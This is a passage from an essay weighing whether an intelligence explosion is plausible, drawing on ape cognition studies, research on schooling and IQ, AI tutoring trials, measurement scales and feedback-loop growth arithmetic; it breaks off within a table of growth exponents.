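Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They also predict that it will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think forecasting differs from chess, where huge amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage. Much of the error in a good election forecast comes from things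 nobody can know yet, so a well-trained team with good polls may already be close to the best possible score.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that humans evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting ability, so he saw no reason to think evolution had produced it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim had always been about a modern team with training, data and software, not about unaided brains.

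Alexander's objection still has some merit once that misunderstanding is cleared up, because better polls help a team only as far as its members can weigh the evidence, and a machine might weigh it better. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts some of Narayanan and Kapoor's points, such as the slow spread of AI in safety-critical fields, but argues that they understate AI's impact. Even if the prediction about forecasting holds, Narayanan and Kapoor chose that task because they think it leaves little room for improvement, and designing AI systems may leave far more.

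The internet is a difficult case for their view. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that most knowledge work now goes through the internet, yet the effects on productivity have been small. If ability lay mostly in tools, one might expect a bigger change from giving office workers access to much of the world's knowledge. Narayanan could answer that the change took decades and that productivity measures what firms produce, not what workers can do.

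### Language models as a way of passing on culture

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, apply the cultural view to machines. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. For example, a market price sums up thousands of facts about supply and demand that buyers don't need to know. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and co-author of the paper, writes on his website that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. He considers language models more like a new way of retrieving information than like minds.

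If this is right, a language model is more like a very good library than a new scientist. It would make education more effective, but it would not invent things itself. Farrell and colleagues give a strongly cultural account, but they also accept that culture depends on capable individuals. They write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," because people have to observe the world, form new ideas and test them before there is anything to pass on.

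Farrell and Shalizi (2026) defend the same position a year later in *AI as Social Technology*. But developers no longer train models only to reproduce human writing. As the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic test picks out the attempts that worked, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A library can't learn from its own successes this way, so the cultural description fits a model that drafts application letters better than one that writes and tests research code.

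Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system as a whole worked.

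Evans and colleagues see the same thing inside AI systems. Two of the three had earlier helped study DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this back-and-forth, the models did better on hard problems. Evans and colleagues conclude that the next intelligence explosion will come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and that it will grow like a city.

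One of their examples, that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, counts against them. They cite the social brain hypothesis, which *The lemur baseline* describes as one of several hypotheses about why primates evolved larger brains. If it is correct, social life mattered partly because it led to better brains. Their examples of writing and bureaucracy are stronger, since neither required a new kind of brain.

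A social account of intelligence also doesn't rule out a fast explosion. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results. Hall expected a community of connected machines to be able to improve itself without limit. Such a community would still leave human intelligence behind, as Good predicted.

### What chimpanzees and toddlers can learn

The simplest evidence that brains matter comes from attempts to educate chimpanzees. Around 1950, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much as they would a child. After years of coaching, she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, so later researchers tried sign language. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee called Nim about 125 signs, but Nim did not build longer and longer sentences the way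 children do.

Human upbringing has some effect on apes. *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a review of a book by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, discusses evidence that captive apes can understand what people intend. Researchers disagree about whether living with people changes how apes understand others or only how they behave. Either way, no ape has learned enough from people to begin a secondary education. Human culture can turn a baby into an engineer but does very little for a chimpanzee, so the difference in ability must lie in the animal.

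In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans to find out how their abilities differ. The children were too young to have learned to read or started school. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

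The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, getting about 68 percent correct, while the orangutans got about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent correct and the apes about half that. In one task, the experimenter showed how to open a tube with food inside. The children copied the method, while apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

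Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special talent for learning from others, which appears early and makes their other abilities possible. Herrmann told the Los Angeles Times that people need these social skills to acquire language and mathematics. This partly reconciles the two sides, since the brain matters a great deal but may do so mainly by allowing people to learn from their culture.

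The study can't show that this is the only important difference. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. Their equal scores on physical tasks therefore don't show that adults of the two species reason equally well about the physical world. Humans also ran the social tests, so only the children were watching their own species.

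Later results raise doubts about how much the tests measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either brain size matters less than people suppose, or the tests are too easy or too narrow to show what a larger brain adds.

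Chollet argues in his essay that children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language or human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies, in his response for MIRI, that the brain's visual system also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, and nobody concludes from this that the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have always grown up among other people, so the brain could evolve to rely on them. The reply is persuasive, but human intelligence still requires culture as much as it requires a human brain.

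Yudkowsky also gives an example that supports the case for culture. To illustrate how a gap in ability can look like magic, he imagines showing someone from 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person would not see how it could cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017, so the whole gap came from culture.

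### Keeping one of the two the same

Species differ in their brains and in everything that comes with them, but experiments on people can keep brains roughly alike and vary only how much people can learn from one another. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Derex and colleagues put 366 people into groups of two, four, eight or sixteen to play a computer game. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In each round, players chose which to make and could then learn from what others in their group had made.

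In the game, larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both tools in use. The players had much the same abilities in every condition, so the groups' results differed because of how many people they could learn from. This supports Kremer's idea that larger populations keep and produce more technology. But a group of sixteen is more likely than a pair to include one unusually good player whom everyone else can copy, so differences between individuals may explain part of the result. The game also gave players tools to copy and improve, so it provides little evidence about how people invent something entirely new.

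The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth comes closer to the opposite comparison. It began in the United States in the early 1970s and gave children of about 13 a university entrance test meant for much older pupils. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow looked at 1,586 participants in the top 1 percent for mathematical ability, more than 25 years after the test.

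Among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was true even within the top 1 percent. If education and access to tools were all that limited people, early scores should have made no difference among those with doctorates, so it seems that something about the individual still mattered after a great deal of schooling.

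A test score at 13, though, reflects 13 years of upbringing and teaching as well as the brain's inborn design. People with higher scores may have gone to better universities for the same degree, and success can bring grants and better colleagues, which lead to more success. Patents and publications are also partly competitive. If two people are working on the same invention, a small advantage may decide who gets the patent but make little difference to what gets invented.

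The study shows that ability still varies among people with similar schooling, but not that schooling matters little. A gifted child who never learned algebra would be unlikely to patent a computer chip. Everyone in the comparison had a degree, so the study doesn't measure how much people would achieve without schooling.

### How minds and tools combine

The important question for an intelligence explosion is how much ability would change if the mind improved while culture and tools stayed the same. Asking what share of human ability comes from the brain may be a mistake, like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

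Suppose a researcher has a mind rated 5 and tools and knowledge also rated 5. These are invented numbers, and the answer depends on how the two combine:

- If ability is the product of the two, it starts at 25, and doubling the mind's rating doubles it to 50.
- If the weaker of the two sets the limit, ability starts at 5 and stays at 5 however good the mind becomes.

Chollet's factory follows the weakest-link rule, since a faster conveyor belt alone produces nothing extra. Yudkowsky expects something closer to multiplication. The studies don't fit either rule exactly. Nim and Viki had far more access to culture than any wild chimpanzee but gained little from it, which suggests their minds were the limit. In the experiment, larger groups did better even though their members had similar minds, so group size was a limit. Among people with doctorates, who have about as much access to culture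 as anyone, individual differences still seem to matter.

A better mind would therefore probably add some ability even if the world's knowledge and tools stayed the same, contrary to the strongest version of the cultural view. Yudkowsky's side needs a stronger claim. The studies cover chimpanzees and people, so they can't show whether the benefit continues far above the human range or is soon limited by a shortage of experiments and equipment. The assumption of fixed knowledge and tools also wouldn't apply to an AI that improved its tools as well as its mind.

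### One chess program on three scales

How much a better mind seems to add depends on the unit of measurement. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings rise by a similar number of points each year. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The programs' improvement is therefore exponential when measured in odds, though researchers often call it linear because they measure it in Elo.

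The table shows a hypothetical program that starts with the same Elo rating as an opponent who never improves. The program gains 100 Elo points a year, and draws are left out for simplicity.

| Year | Elo points above the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
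| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns are based on the same games, but the program's Elo rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of games won rises more and more slowly. A believer in explosive growth could correctly cite the odds, and a sceptic could correctly cite the share of wins.

The choice of scale also affects loop gain, the size of each improvement relative to the last. Suppose each year's gain in the program makes the next year's gain possible. Measured in Elo, the second gain is the same size as the first, so the loop gain is exactly 1. Measured in odds it is about 1.8, and in games won it is about 0.86. Whether ideas multiply or die away, in Turing's terms, can therefore depend on the scale, unless what multiplies has a natural unit, as neutrons do.

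Intelligence has no natural unit. An IQ score shows where a person stands compared with others of the same age, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't 50 percent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. This is a problem for both Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly.

### Which claims depend on the scale

Some claims about an explosion remain true or false whatever scale people use. Others need a scale to mean anything definite.

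| Claim | Does it depend on the scale? |
|---|---|
| Progress is linear, exponential or super-exponential | Yes |
| Improvements bring diminishing returns | Yes, if it means smaller gains in ability for the same effort |
| This year brought as much progress as the last five | Yes, because it compares different stretches of the scale |
| Ability would grow without limit by a certain date | Not if both scales are open-ended in the same way |
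| AI researchers reached a certain level sooner than people alone would have | No |
| A machine can do every intellectual task that people can | No |

Comparing dates avoids much of the problem. Suppose AI systems take six months to design a model that human researchers would have needed five years to design. The work went ten times as fast, whether the model's improvement is measured in Elo points or in odds of winning. Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion, years of advances in months, works best as a comparison of this kind. But nobody can observe how long the human researchers would have taken.

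A quantity that grows to infinity by a fixed date also does so when measured on many other scales. Its logarithm, for example, reaches infinity by the same date. Ord points out that this fails if one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 10 tasks, then one in 1,000, and eventually none. Its average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but its accuracy only rises from 90 to 99.9 and then 100 percent. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how something is measured and not from the thing itself.

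He has the same worry about a widely used measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is how long a task a system can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time skilled people need. It has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of tasks in the test perfectly, at any length. The system could still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

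Many economic models measure efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency here means how much work a system of fixed ability does with a given amount of computing power. It has a natural unit, since a system that becomes twice as efficient can do the work of twice as many researchers. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion in the amount of labour and leave out any gain in intelligence. They may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But they could also overstate it, because even unlimited computing power might not let today's kinds of system succeed at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

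## How much schooling, parenting and tools raise human ability

IQ has no natural unit, but researchers can use it to compare people who had more schooling or a better home with similar people who did not. Decades of these comparisons have found real gains, though most are modest and some fade. For the intelligence explosion argument, the size of these gains matters less than whether each gain leads to another at least as large.

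### IQ points and standard deviations

Test-makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. A gain of 5 points, a third of a standard deviation, would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

Researchers who study teaching usually report results in standard deviations of the test they used, since a mark in physics isn't equivalent to a mark in French. This can make very different gains look alike. Half an hour of reading about gene editing might raise a student's score on a quiz about it by 0.3 standard deviations, but raising their IQ by 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points, is much harder.

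### What a year of school adds

Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so educated people's high intelligence test scores don't show that school raised their scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that used three designs to try to get round this problem.

| Design | Who is compared | Gain per extra year of education | Average age at the later test |
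|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | People with the same score when young but different amounts of education afterwards | 1.2 points | 63 |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who didn't | 2.1 points | 48 |
| School-entry date | Children just old enough to start school a year earlier and children just too young | 5.2 points | 10 |

The average across all three is 3.4 points, but the differences between the designs are more informative.

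The most convincing evidence comes from laws that made pupils stay in school longer, because those pupils did not choose the extra schooling. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in the 1960s and early 1970s. Its municipalities made the change at different times, so men of the same age had different amounts of schooling depending on where they grew up. Researchers compared the scores of over 100,000 of these men on the army's entrance test and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*. Most of the pupils affected would otherwise have left at about 14, so a fifth year at university may not raise scores as much.

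The school-entry studies show the largest gains, perhaps partly because they test children soon after the lessons. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed these children into adulthood, and they advise caution about the size of these gains.

The earlier-score design covers the longest period, but it can overstate the effect of education because tests are imprecise. Suppose two boys both score 110 at age 12, but one's real level is 114 and the other's is 106. The first is more likely to go to university and will probably score higher at 60. Researchers using this design would attribute the whole difference to his education. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for this imprecision.

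Estimates of how long the gains last also depend on the study design. In the earlier-score studies, a year of education raised scores by 2.2 points at age 18 but only 0.5 at 83. The law-change studies show no such decline. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob conclude that education is the most durable way of raising intelligence found so far, which seems right, though few other methods have produced lasting gains.

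Nobody knows whether the gains from each year of school simply add up, so a gain of 3.4 points per year may not mean a gain of about 41 points over twelve years. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expect each further year to bring less, but they knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

### General ability or particular skills

Practising vocabulary will raise a pupil's score on a vocabulary test without necessarily making her better at thinking. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on every broad kind of test, including tests of reasoning and memory that need no outside knowledge. But in the school-entry studies, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of directly taught material and 3.8 on other tests. Most of the studies also used single tests, so they can't show whether education improves the general ability that all the tests share.

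Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling raised working memory, learned knowledge and fluid intelligence. This is evidence that school teaches more than facts, although children can improve on reasoning tests for more than one reason. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schoolwork may exercise reasoning and memory enough to develop them, but also that pupils may learn strategies and get used to taking tests.

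The dispute matters less for self-improvement than it might seem, because particular skills such as algebra also help people make better tools. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their work or health.

### Growing up in a different home

Parents give their children genes as well as a home, and adoption separates the two. In *Family environment and the malleability of cognitive ability* (2015), Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues used Swedish registers to find 436 sets of full brothers in which at least one grew up with a biological parent and at least one with adoptive parents. The brothers' IQ scores came from the test that nearly all Swedish men took for military service at 18 to 20.

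Among full brothers, those who were adopted scored 4.4 points higher on average. Among 2,341 sets of half-brothers, the difference was 3.2 points. Based on the law-change estimate, growing up in a different home raised the adopted full brothers' scores about as much as two extra years of school would.

The gain also depended on the adoptive parents' education. Kendler and colleagues rated parents' education on five steps, from under nine years to more than twelve, and each extra step for the adoptive parents came with 1.7 more IQ points. Where the adoptive parents were at least two and a half steps above the biological parents, the adopted brother scored 7.6 points higher than the brother raised at home. In the few families where the biological parents were at least two steps above the adoptive ones, he scored 3.8 points lower. This last result is the most persuasive part of the study, because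 if families had simply given up their brighter sons, those sons should have scored higher wherever they went.

But education explains only about one point of the 4.4. Swedish agencies screened adoptive couples for health, personality and a stable marriage, so the couples probably differed from the biological parents in ways the registers don't record.

Some earlier studies found much larger gains. In France, 32 children of very poor parents who grew up in upper-middle-class homes had an average IQ of 111, while their siblings who stayed behind averaged 95. The sample is tiny, but one would expect a larger change of circumstances to produce a larger gain. Within the range of the Swedish data, the gain rose steadily with the difference in parents' education and showed no sign of levelling off. But the gain from escaping poverty can't be repeated, and nobody has found an upbringing that produces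 a gain as large as the French one in children who are already comfortable.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob note that the effects of preschool and other targeted programmes have usually faded by early adulthood. In UVA Today's *IQ of Children in Better-Educated Households is Higher, Study Indicates*, Eric Turkheimer, who worked on the Swedish study, contrasts such programmes with adoption. A programme such as Head Start, the American preschool scheme for poor families, lasts for a limited time, whereas adopted children stay in their new homes. The gains from longer schooling may last for a similar reason. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that it leads people into more complex jobs, which keep their minds in practice.

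If that is right, each generation spends part of its effort maintaining gains it has already made, whereas a program keeps what it has learned as long as someone keeps the file.

### Whole populations

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three points a decade, though the pace varied. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports rises of 7 or 8 points a decade in some countries.

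A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 30 points in a century, or two standard deviations. An average adult of the 1920s would therefore score about 70 by today's standards, below roughly 98 percent of people now. It is hard to believe that half the adults of the 1920s were less capable than someone who scores 70 today. People have apparently improved much more at the kinds of problems the tests contain than at thinking in general. The changes in specific abilities fit this reading, since abstract reasoning and vocabulary improved while rote calculation and some spatial abilities declined.

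In several countries the rise has since stopped or reversed. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), by Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, uses the military test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose at first, then fell among men born after 1975.

*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) uses registers that identify brothers to show that both the rise and the fall in scores appear between brothers with the same mother and father. If scores had fallen because less able parents had more children, as one genetic theory held, the national average would have dropped but brothers in the same family would have shown no trend. Something in the environment must have raised the scores and then lowered them.

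Hanson argued to Chalmers that rising IQ would make people superintelligent anyway, but he assumed that scores would keep rising by three points a decade. The fall in Norwegian IQ scores shows that this assumption doesn't hold, and most of his objection depends on it. The fall also shows that a whole country's gains can reverse within a generation.

The fall may be partly a side effect of better tools. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes sharp Norwegian declines in arithmetic and vocabulary. One explanation is that people now leave arithmetic to machines and the vocabulary test is out of date. Another is that people specialise in different skills than earlier generations did, so the tests no longer measure quite the same thing. A young man with a phone can do harder calculations than his grandfather could and still score lower on a test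 that doesn't allow one. Engelbart would not have counted this as a decline, because he treated a person and their tools as one system.

### Tutors, human and artificial

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported a much larger effect from individual tutoring. Pupils with their own tutor, he wrote, did about two standard deviations better than pupils in an ordinary class, enough to take an average pupil past 98 percent of the class. Since no country can afford a tutor for every child, Bloom asked how schools might get the same result more cheaply. Educators call this the two-sigma problem, after the Greek letter for the standard deviation.

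People who build AI tutors often cite Bloom, but they have found much smaller gains than he did. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, pharmacy students who used one of four AI tutors scored slightly higher than those who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested a revision platform with British pupils preparing for the science exams taken at 16 and found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. That figure is less reliable because almost a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more of those pupils were in the group without the platform.

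A more impressive result comes from a Harvard physics course, where students who used an AI tutor averaged 4.4 on the test afterwards, against 3.6 for students who attended the class (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Gregory Kestin and his colleagues gave the tutor the same feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer (KQED). This was a demanding comparison, because Kestin's students work through problems together instead of sitting through lectures. But expert teachers built this tutor around their own course, so it would be a mistake to expect the same result from an ordinary chatbot.

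In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested Google's own model and report that 165 British pupils did at least as well with it as with human tutors who also taught by text chat. Expert tutors checked every message from the model and approved about three-quarters of them with almost no changes, so the pupils were taught by the model and a human tutor together.

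*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring on material from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. It reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors, meaning that the gains differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. A difference of nearly that size would still matter, because the whole effect of a tutoring platform may be a third of a standard deviation.

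An AI tutor only as good as a human tutor would still be a large change, because an operator could copy it for every pupil with a screen. That would mostly remove Bloom's problem of the cost of one-to-one tutoring, though pupils would still learn at a human pace.

### Doing well with the tool and learning from it

People often do better work with AI, but the best-known trial found that the same help can leave them less able to do the work once it is taken away.

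In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students who used something like ordinary ChatGPT earned practice grades 48 percent higher than students without AI, and those who used a version that gave teacher-designed hints earned grades 127 percent higher. When all the students then took an exam without help, the ordinary ChatGPT group scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because they had used it to get answers.

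The hints mostly prevented this harm, but the students who received them did not clearly beat the students without AI in the exam. The hint group's grades had more than doubled during practice, but almost none of that gain remained. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the trial suggests but doesn't prove that better design removes the damage.

Later trials are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay on it, and let some of them use AI. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, and they also wrote better essays without help.

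Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. A few had it write the essay for them. Their essays earned higher marks, but their advantage was gone a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but if about half the students had access to AI, only six or seven had it write their essay.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Lecturers designed the AI tools for their own courses, and the students did better in supervised exams taken without AI. The trial's size makes it probably the best evidence so far that AI can leave people knowing more. The gains also seem large when people do the practising themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised showing empathy while an AI system judged and guided them. They improved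 by about one standard deviation on most measures.

The evidence on skilled work is mixed, and some of it bears directly on AI research. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who had AI help while learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another study they cite, senior patent lawyers' unaided writing improved after a period of drafting with AI, but there was no such improvement among junior lawyers, who still need practice to become senior ones.

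### Whether the gains compound within one life

If having more ability made it much easier to gain more, children who started ahead would benefit more from each year of school, and the gap would keep widening. Researchers call this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more. Judd and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. Schooling raised the scores of children from rich and poor homes by similar amounts, regardless of whether their genes predicted high or low scores.

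*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic differences linked to longer schooling, or to higher intelligence, as a natural experiment, and finds that schooling and intelligence affect each other to a similar degree. An extra 3.6 years of schooling (one standard deviation) raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations. If higher intelligence raises schooling by about the same proportion, an initial gain in intelligence would lead, through extra schooling, to a further gain of 0.57 × 0.57, or about a third of the original. The true figure may well be lower, since the method assumes that these genes don't directly affect both schooling and intelligence.

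### Whether parents pass their gains on

The Norwegian school reform lets researchers follow the gain into the next generation. Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2005), in *Why the Apple Doesn't Fall Far*, compared the children of parents who went through the old seven-year system with the children of parents who had to stay for nine years. They had records of how much schooling 172,671 of these children had completed by 2000, when they were 25 to 35.

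In Norway, as elsewhere, more educated parents tend to have more educated children. But when parents got extra schooling because of the law, Black and colleagues found little sign that their children got more schooling as a result. The only clear effect was that mothers' extra schooling increased their sons' schooling. In the working paper, Black and colleagues attribute the usual similarity between parents' and children's education mainly to family characteristics and inherited ability.

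The loop gain in years of schooling would reach 1 only if every extra year for the parents produced an extra year for the child. An effect that large would probably have been visible in so big a sample. The reform also improved the quality of schools, which should have made the effect look bigger than it was. But it mainly affected people with the least schooling, and two more years of school might do more for the children of someone who reached university as a result.

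Other studies also find that the effect is limited, but they disagree about which parent's education matters. Black and colleagues describe a study of adopted children that found an effect only for the father's education, and a British study that found one only for the mother's. In the United States, extra schooling for either parent made the child less likely to repeat a year.

A later survey, *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, covers 21 studies of children's education and cognition that take genes into account. In one of them, parents' education still predicted their children's education after the researchers adjusted for the children's own genetic scores. These scores capture only part of what children inherit, so some of the remaining link may be genetic.

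Among the Swedish brothers, each step up in the adoptive parents' education was associated with roughly 1.7 more IQ points for the child. In the middle of the scale, a step is about a year and a half of schooling. The table compares this with what the same schooling would have added to the parents' own scores.

| Estimate of what a year of schooling adds | Gain for the parents from one step | Gain for the child | Loop gain |
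|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points (earlier score) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.95 |
| 2.1 points (changes in the law) | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 3.7 points (the Norwegian reform) | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| 5.2 points (school-entry date) | 7.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 |

Using the half-brothers' figure of 1.9 points would raise the top row slightly above 1. But the calculation overstates the effect of schooling, because it includes the effects of everything else that educated parents tend to have, such as money, books and their own inherited ability. The Norwegian results suggest that schooling itself accounts for only a small part of the total. A figure of about a half or less seems most likely, which would mean that a gain in one generation fades over the next few unless schools produce it again.

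The loop is also very slow. Mothers in the Norwegian sample were on average about 22 years older than their children, and the sample over-represented people who became parents young.

### Gains that spread outside the family

A loop gain measured between parents and children misses most of the ways education could reinforce itself. Suppose an extra two years at school lead a girl to become an engineer, and she helps design a faster computer chip. Her own children may stay at school no longer than they would have anyway, so a study like the Norwegian one would show no effect. Yet everyone who buys the chip benefits, including the people who design the next one. Such a study would also miss a good teacher's effect on the thousands of pupils she may teach, because it counts only her own children.

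Schooling can also help pay for further improvement by raising earnings. Black and colleagues estimate that each year of schooling from Norway's reform raised men's earnings by about 4 percent and women's by about 5 percent. Governments tax those earnings and can spend the money on schools and laboratories, though some of the benefit goes on the longer training that new scientists need. Nobody has a natural experiment that isolates the whole of this wider loop. Norway's reform can't do so because municipalities that kept children at school for different lengths of time all used the same science.

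The weak link between parents and children is therefore strong evidence against schooling or parenting causing an explosion within families, but only weak evidence against civilisation improving itself. Kremer's model relies almost entirely on improvement across civilisation, since an invention helps everybody and not just the inventor's children.

AI tools complicate this, because they can help people build better tools without anyone having learned anything. A developer who writes better research code with an AI assistant may help to produce a better assistant, even if she would fail a test on the code the next day. The improvement may then be entirely in the tool, whereas in Engelbart's plan people became more capable along with their tools.

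## How feedback strength and cycle time decide whether growth runs away

If parents pass on only half of a gain to their children, the gain fades over a few generations. If children grew up in a month, it would still fade, only sooner. Feedback strength, which here is the fraction passed on, determines whether improvements grow or fade, and generation time determines how quickly. Education and machine self-improvement could differ in one of these but not the other.

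### Four cases

With a loop gain of 0.2, one unit of improvement, such as a better teaching method or research program, leads to a further 0.2 units in the next round, then 0.04, then 0.008, and the total approaches 1.25 units. For any loop gain *g* between 0 and 1, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *g*). With a loop gain of 1.2, the increments are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

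The table shows each loop gain for two round lengths, 25 years (roughly a human generation) and six months. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of either process.

| Loop gain | Length of a round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 years | The total reaches 1.24 units after 50 years and settles at 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 6 months | The total reaches 1.24 units after one year and settles at 1.25 |
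| 1.2 | 25 years | The fifth increment, after a century, is about 2.07 units |
| 1.2 | 6 months | After ten years, the latest increment is about 38 units |

When the loop gain is 0.2, faster rounds don't change the final total. A loop gain of about a half or less between parents and children would also give a fixed total. When the loop gain is 1.2, the length of a round matters much more. A process with six-month rounds completes fifty of them in 25 years, and its increments grow about 9,100-fold. A process with 25-year rounds would need that much growth in a single round to keep up.

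Even the bottom row shows only exponential growth, because each increment is 20 percent larger than the last. For growth to be faster than exponential, the loop gain must rise or the rounds must get shorter.

### The growth equation

Most economic models of an intelligence explosion ignore separate rounds and treat growth as continuous. They usually start from this equation:

*Rate of change of A = k × A^r*

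Here *A* is the capability of the AI system, or the level of technology, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly *A* affects the speed of further progress. Doubling *A* doubles yearly progress if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

Suppose the first doubling takes one year. The exponent then determines how long each later doubling takes.

| Exponent *r* | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Kind of growth |
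|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 75 years | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.7 years | 3.3 years | Singular, infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | Just under 2 years | Singular, infinite after 2 years |

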